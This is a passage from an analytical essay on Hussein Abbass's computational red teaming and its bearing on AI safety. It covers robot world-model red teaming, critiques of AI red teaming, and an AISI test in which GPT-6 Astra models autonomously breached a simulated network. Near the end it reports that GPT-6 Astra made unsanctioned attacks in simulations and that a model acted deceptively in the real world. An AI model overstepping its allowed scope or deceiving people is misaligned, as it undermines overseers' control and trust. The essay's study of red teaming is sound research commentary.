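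The paper lists ten ground events from the start of the search and ten from the end. The earlier ones last about 15 minutes on average and the later ones about 35. The table labels these figures as end times, but most are smaller than the start times, so they must be durations in seconds. It is unsurprising that longer disruptions cause longer delays. An airport would learn more from the places and times that the search selected, but the paper reports those inconsistently.

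The second case study is about human behaviour. In a laboratory experiment, people played a game against computers to test the effects of deceptive strategies and of noise in the information they received. A player may find it hard to tell noise from deception, because either can produce a false signal, but the remedies differ. Averaging several readings reduces random noise but doesn't help against an opponent who misleads consistently.

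For the third, Abbass's team used brain data from air traffic controllers in real time. UNSW's *Combining man and machine* describes controllers at EUROCONTROL's experimental centre in Brétigny, France, who handled simulated traffic while sensors on their scalps recorded their brains' electrical activity as an electroencephalogram (EEG). Abbass wanted human and machine to merge into one system, with the machine doing the calculations and forecasts while the controller concentrated on judgement. He told the university that his team was ready to introduce such systems in education and training, although it was still analysing the controllers' data.

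The team did build and test a workstation that adapts to the controller. Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) report in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* that it responded to EEG signals and traffic complexity, and that four operators performed better with the adaptation switched on. They rightly call this work preliminary, because even if the adaptation had no effect, all four would do better with it one time in 16 by chance.

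Their own experiment, with twelve student controllers, gives the idea more support. The automation came on mostly during heavy traffic and reduced the students' mental workload, partly by hiding non-critical alerts and aircraft that were not going to enter the student's sector. This is a sensible way to clear a crowded screen, but it depends on correctly forecasting where each aircraft will go.

A smaller part of the Canberra group's EEG work shows how difficult brain signals are to interpret. In *Visual and auditory reaction time for air traffic controllers* (2014), Abbass, Tang and colleagues gave five controllers, with an average of 18 years' experience, a six-minute test. The controllers had to click a mouse when they saw or heard a "1" and do nothing for a "2". Correct clicks took about 344 milliseconds on average for numbers on the screen and 230 for spoken ones, but they were more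 accurate with the visual signals. The researchers conclude that extra visual cues could overload controllers. This goes well beyond the evidence, because the test contained no air traffic.

They also looked for brain activity that accompanied mistakes, hoping to build an alarm. Slow "theta" waves at the front of the head rose with both correct responses to visual targets (correlations of about 0.6) and missed targets (about 0.7). Correct responses and misses could not both rise if they were measured as shares of the same targets. They are probably counts, which both go up when a block of the test contains more targets, as some blocks did by design. Faster "alpha" waves along the middle of the head rose only with misses, which makes them a better candidate for an alarm. The data come from only five people, so the finding needs a larger trial.

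*Indexing Mental Workload During Simulated Air Traffic Control Tasks* (Radüntz, Fürstenau and colleagues, 2020) reports that Abbass's group suggested separating only high workload from low and ignoring the middle range. This goal is much more modest than merging a brain with a machine and, on this evidence, more realistic.

### The ethics of an exercise

A pretend attack can teach someone how to carry out a real one. Abbass gives the example of a person who learns to break into a computer system during an exercise and later uses the skill to commit fraud. He therefore grades nine roles by risk:

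- Very high: the designer and the thinker.
- Medium: the technician, the auditor and the observer.
- Low: the stakeholder, the communicator, the legal adviser and the documenter.

Putting the designer and the thinker at the top makes sense, because they probably understand best why an attack works. The low grade for the documenter is more doubtful, because a full record of a successful attack is also a set of instructions, and whoever writes it may end up knowing as much as the designer.

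The chapter also covers the ethics of estimating the budget. If a client pays for an exercise but has no money left for repairs, the weaknesses remain and other people now know about them.

Amin's system works only if the controller takes the computer's requests for ordinary ones, which raises a question of consent. Volunteers can agree beforehand to an experiment with staged requests, but staff whose daily work a Shadow CRT Machine was following could not easily opt out. The machine would also hold an up-to-date list of the operation's weak points, so the people running the machine would belong in the book's highest risk grade.

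## What the method offers the analysis of AI risk

In the first chapter of the 2015 book, Abbass argues that nobody can fully automate a red-teaming exercise. He then considers what red teaming can contribute to artificial intelligence, including as a way to assess how intelligent a machine is. Both subjects were fairly theoretical in 2015, but they are practical now that AI models can carry out long attacks on computer networks without help.

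### Red teaming as a test of intelligence

The best-known test of machine intelligence is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine does well if the judge can't tell which is which. Abbass discusses this test and then turns to computational red teaming as a way to assess intelligence.

A red teaming test would reward different abilities from a test of whether a machine sounds human. Suppose a machine has to schedule a hospital's operating theatres for a week. The red team closes one theatre, removes three surgeons through illness and adds emergency patients, and the machine's score is the number of operations that still start on time. The machine then changes sides and looks for the disruption that would ruin someone else's schedule. It could do well at both tasks without sounding human, and speaking fluently would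 not prevent a machine from failing both.

The weakness of such a test is that the score depends on the opponent, so we can interpret it only if we know how strong the red team was. A machine proves very little by surviving a weak red team, and it may still schedule better than any hospital manager even if a brilliant red team beats it.

### What Abbass has said about AI risk

Abbass's public comments on AI are mostly about trust. In 2017, after Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to a robot named Sophia, he objected in The Conversation's *An AI professor explains three concerns about granting citizenship to robot Sophia* that the technology was not yet trustworthy. He wrote that researchers had no reliable way to ensure that intelligent systems would always behave ethically, or to prevent "a wrong action with catastrophic consequences". He doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is. The article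 uses the phrase "existential risk" to describe a risk to citizenship.

Three years later he was more concerned about alarm over AI. He told IEEE Computational Intelligence Magazine (2020) that people should be "wisely concerned" about AI, understanding its risks and trying to reduce them without becoming so risk-averse that they lose its benefits. It saddened him that some people spent their energy scaring others away from AI. He preferred to teach students to design ethical systems, and expected the gains from such teaching to far exceed the potential risks. He also thought AI's momentum made it inconceivable that "we should or can try stopping it".

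That last remark confuses two questions that a good red team would have separated. Momentum may make AI hard to stop, but it has no bearing on whether stopping would be wise. His faith in education also leaves a gap, because well-taught designers still make mistakes that somebody has to find. His research at the time did address this gap, as the projects he listed included autonomous AI testing and formal methods for trust assurance, though not red teaming by name.

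### Red teaming a robot's model of the world

The clearest later use of Abbass's scheme in AI safety comes from robotics. Sheetz and colleagues, at the University of Michigan and NASA's Johnson Space Center, turned levels 2 to 4 of CRT into a procedure that people and computers carry out together to improve a robot's model of its surroundings before a missing detail causes an accident. They write the model as M = (S, A), where S is a set of states and A is a set of actions.

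Take a robot that has to put a bottle of bleach away in a cupboard. The team would go through three steps:

1. List the possibilities. A program lists combinations of a starting state, an action and a resulting state. Five states and four actions give 5 × 4 × 5 = 100 combinations. In one of them the bottle is on the table, the robot picks it up, and the bottle ends up on the floor. The team decides which combinations to allow, rule out or prepare for.
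2. Challenge the assumptions. For each action, the program lists what has to be true beforehand and what should be true afterwards. Putting the bottle away assumes that the cupboard is unlocked and that the door will stay shut, so the team might add a check of the door.
3. Revise the model. A red chatbot asks broader questions, such as whether independent sources list failures in this field. Someone may now remember that children live in the house, and the team adds a state for a child in the room.

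The team then repeats the steps with the new model. In the experiments, the red side was almost entirely a simple chatbot that followed a prepared dialogue. The blue side was ChatGPT and one of the paper's authors. ChatGPT made many suggestions but struggled to turn them into usable changes, so the author narrowed them to between two and five at each level.

The most detailed experiment concerned a team of robots on Mars. Ten rounds of the three steps produced 30 models, and the researchers tested each on 200 random planning tasks. Each step improved on the one before, but the gains flattened around the sixth round, when the exercise began to repeat. Sheetz and colleagues take the plateau as a sign that the model had learned enough to plan safely. It could also mean that the chatbot had run out of new questions, much as the MITRE search had run out of settings to change.

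They also ran five rounds in each of eight domains: a lunar habitat, the Mars team, household repairs, cleaning, foreign travel, car maintenance and two scenarios based on films. In one film scenario a robot protects people from a nuclear missile, and in the other an AI supports the crew of a spaceship. The failures that the plans had to handle came from outside documents, including the Center for AI Safety's overview of catastrophic AI risks. This was a good precaution, because a team that chose the failures itself would probably pick hazards it had already thought of.

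A standard planning program solved 350 of the 400 tasks with the resulting models. It solved all 50 household repair tasks but only 39 for the spaceship and 32 for the missile attack, so the method did worst in the two domains closest to what people usually mean by catastrophic AI risk. The researchers attribute this to the domains' complexity and expect more rounds to help. They may be right, but in the Mars domain the gains stopped after only one more round than these two received.

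Two real robots went through 12 trials with hazards in their way and responded correctly in 10. Both failures came from the household robot, which missed hazards because the lighting changed how colours looked to its camera, a problem that a better model of danger would not fix.

The experiments show that the procedure is workable, but its value over simpler methods remains uncertain. The researchers measured what each level adds by leaving out the levels above it, which doesn't show whether ChatGPT would have improved the models just as much if someone had simply asked it ten times what was missing. The human on the blue team also knew what the method was supposed to achieve. Sheetz and colleagues plan to recruit independent experts, which would deal with that problem.

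### How CRT differs from AI red teaming

AI red teaming is adversarial testing of an AI model or system to find harmful or unsafe behaviour. A typical tester tries to get a chatbot to give dangerous instructions. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) criticise this work for concentrating on flaws in individual models and neglecting the people, software and organisations around them. They want red teams to examine a system at seven stages of its life, from the decision to build it to its retirement. At the start, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI.

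CRT started from the wider system, as in the Sydney Airport study, where delays came from how traffic, runways and taxiways interacted. The same approach would suit many uses of AI. Suppose a clinic has a chatbot that sorts 400 patient messages a day and passes 5% of them to a nurse, who spends 12 minutes on each. The nurse gets 20 messages, which take four hours. During a flu outbreak, the clinic gets 800 messages a day and the chatbot correctly passes on 10%. The nurse now gets 80 messages, which would take 16 hours, in an eight-hour shift. Half of the patients who need a nurse would have to wait, but testers who examined only the chatbot's answers would find nothing wrong.

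Majumdar and colleagues present a framework but don't test it, and they leave to future work the tools that would automatically find risks arising from interactions between components. The airport search was a tool of this kind for a much simpler system. A similar tool would be harder to build for the clinic, because patients' behavior isn't specified in advance the way flights are.

AI red teaming has been moving in the same direction. In 2025, *Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations* described the field as mostly generating prompts and conversations, with little attention to the complex interactions of AI agents, which are models that take actions as well as answer questions. In 2026, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* offered more than 50 simulated environments for attacking such agents, and *OpenART* described environments that evolve.

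The choice of objective is easier to see in CRT than in AI red teaming, because an analyst has to write it as a formula before the search can start. Anyone who thinks the attackers heading for the shore would care more about losing boats can dispute the n² in the formula. In AI red teaming, the developer often helps to arrange the tests, and Majumdar and colleagues report that the field has no consensus on the scope of the tests or how to assess the results. They propose that everyone with a stake in a system agree beforehand on what it should do and must never do. Writing a formula would force those people to be precise, but also to measure harms as different as a wrong diagnosis and a leaked medical record on the same scale.

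The two fields also differ in what counts as a finding. In CRT, it is usually an attack that does well on average in a simulation and still needs checking against reality. An AI red team that gets a dangerous answer out of a chatbot has already seen the real model fail. This considerable advantage shrinks when testers put an agent in a simulated office or bank, because the simulation may be wrong. *OpenART* partly guards against this by accepting a scenario only after trial runs confirm that the scoring distinguishes a safe result from a leak of information. It then reports the attack success rate, the share of attacks that work, for 75 combinations of agents and models.

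Averages are a poor guide to rare disasters. If an agent wipes a patient's record once in 100 runs, an analyst who runs the scenario 30 times, as in the Singapore harbour study, has a 74% chance of never seeing it. With 200 runs the chance is still 13%. Anyone who applies CRT to catastrophic risks would need many more runs, or a search for the worst single outcome instead of the worst average.

Abbass's documented influence on this field is small. Sheetz and colleagues cite the 2011 article and the 2006 paper, but not the 2015 book. Majumdar and colleagues trace red teaming from Prussian war games through the Cold War and cybersecurity to AI without mentioning CRT or citing Abbass. The evolving environments of *OpenART* resemble co-evolution in CRT, but evolutionary search is so widely used that the resemblance is not evidence of borrowing.

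### Can a red team run itself?

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, bears directly on Abbass's claim about automation. It describes how two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help. The network had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

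Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models received only an objective. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. In terms of the book's eight elements, the models explored the possibilities, tried unconventional behaviour and tested strategies, which is most of what people would hire a technical red team to do.

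The models carried out the attack by themselves, but the conditions favoured them. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and neither people nor AI systems responded to the intrusion, although automated protection was running. The network was small and had no real users, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. It is therefore hard to say how they would fare against a real company with alert defenders.

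The test automated the attack, but people decided its purpose, its scope and how much harm was acceptable. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, with help from a security company and a review by the National Cyber Security Centre. Its staff chose the target, defined success, made sure that the victim was fictional, and interpreted the result.

Whether those decisions must stay human depends on what "cannot" means in Abbass's claim. If the claim is about ability, it looks weak. A current model can draft a purpose, a scope and a set of stopping rules for an exercise at a bank, though AISI's test didn't include this task and so gives no evidence of how good the draft would be. Other claims about ability have the same problem. ISACA's *Autonomous Red vs Blue Teaming* warns that automated red teams may lack knowledge of the organisation they are attacking, but the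 organisation could supply much of it. Microsoft's red team says, in a paper covered by SecurityWeek, that only human operators can judge the full range of interactions people might have with AI systems. That is more plausible for a distressed user's conversation with a chatbot than for a break-in with a clear target.

The claim is much stronger if it concerns authority. A hospital's managers can permit an attack on their own network, and they have to answer for it if a patient's scan disappears. A model can advise them that the exercise is worth the risk, but it can't give permission for them or take the blame. Sheetz and colleagues argue similarly that people must take part in the third step of their procedure because it calls for ethical judgement. Better models do little to weaken this argument.

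Somebody also has to enforce the scope of an exercise. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In a separate cyber test with internet access, AISI saw a model act deceptively in the real world without being specifically prompted to. An organisation that hands an exercise to such a model needs technical limits on what the model can reach, as well as written instructions. Google's *The evolving role of the red team* recommends that red teams start gradually, by automating isolated parts of their usual exercises.

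AISI's test also kept Blue's defences fixed, which left out the part of CRT that could help defenders most. The result shows that this network fails, but not which changes would protect it. Cheap automated attackers make that question much easier to study. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 12 attacks on each of 100 versions of the network would come to about $200,000. An evolutionary algorithm could then search for better defences. It would need a finer score than win or lose, because if the attacker always wins, every defence scores zero and the algorithm has no basis for choosing between them. The time the attacker needs would be a better measure. People would still have to decide how much inconvenience the company's staff should accept, since the network that holds out longest may also lock out its own users.
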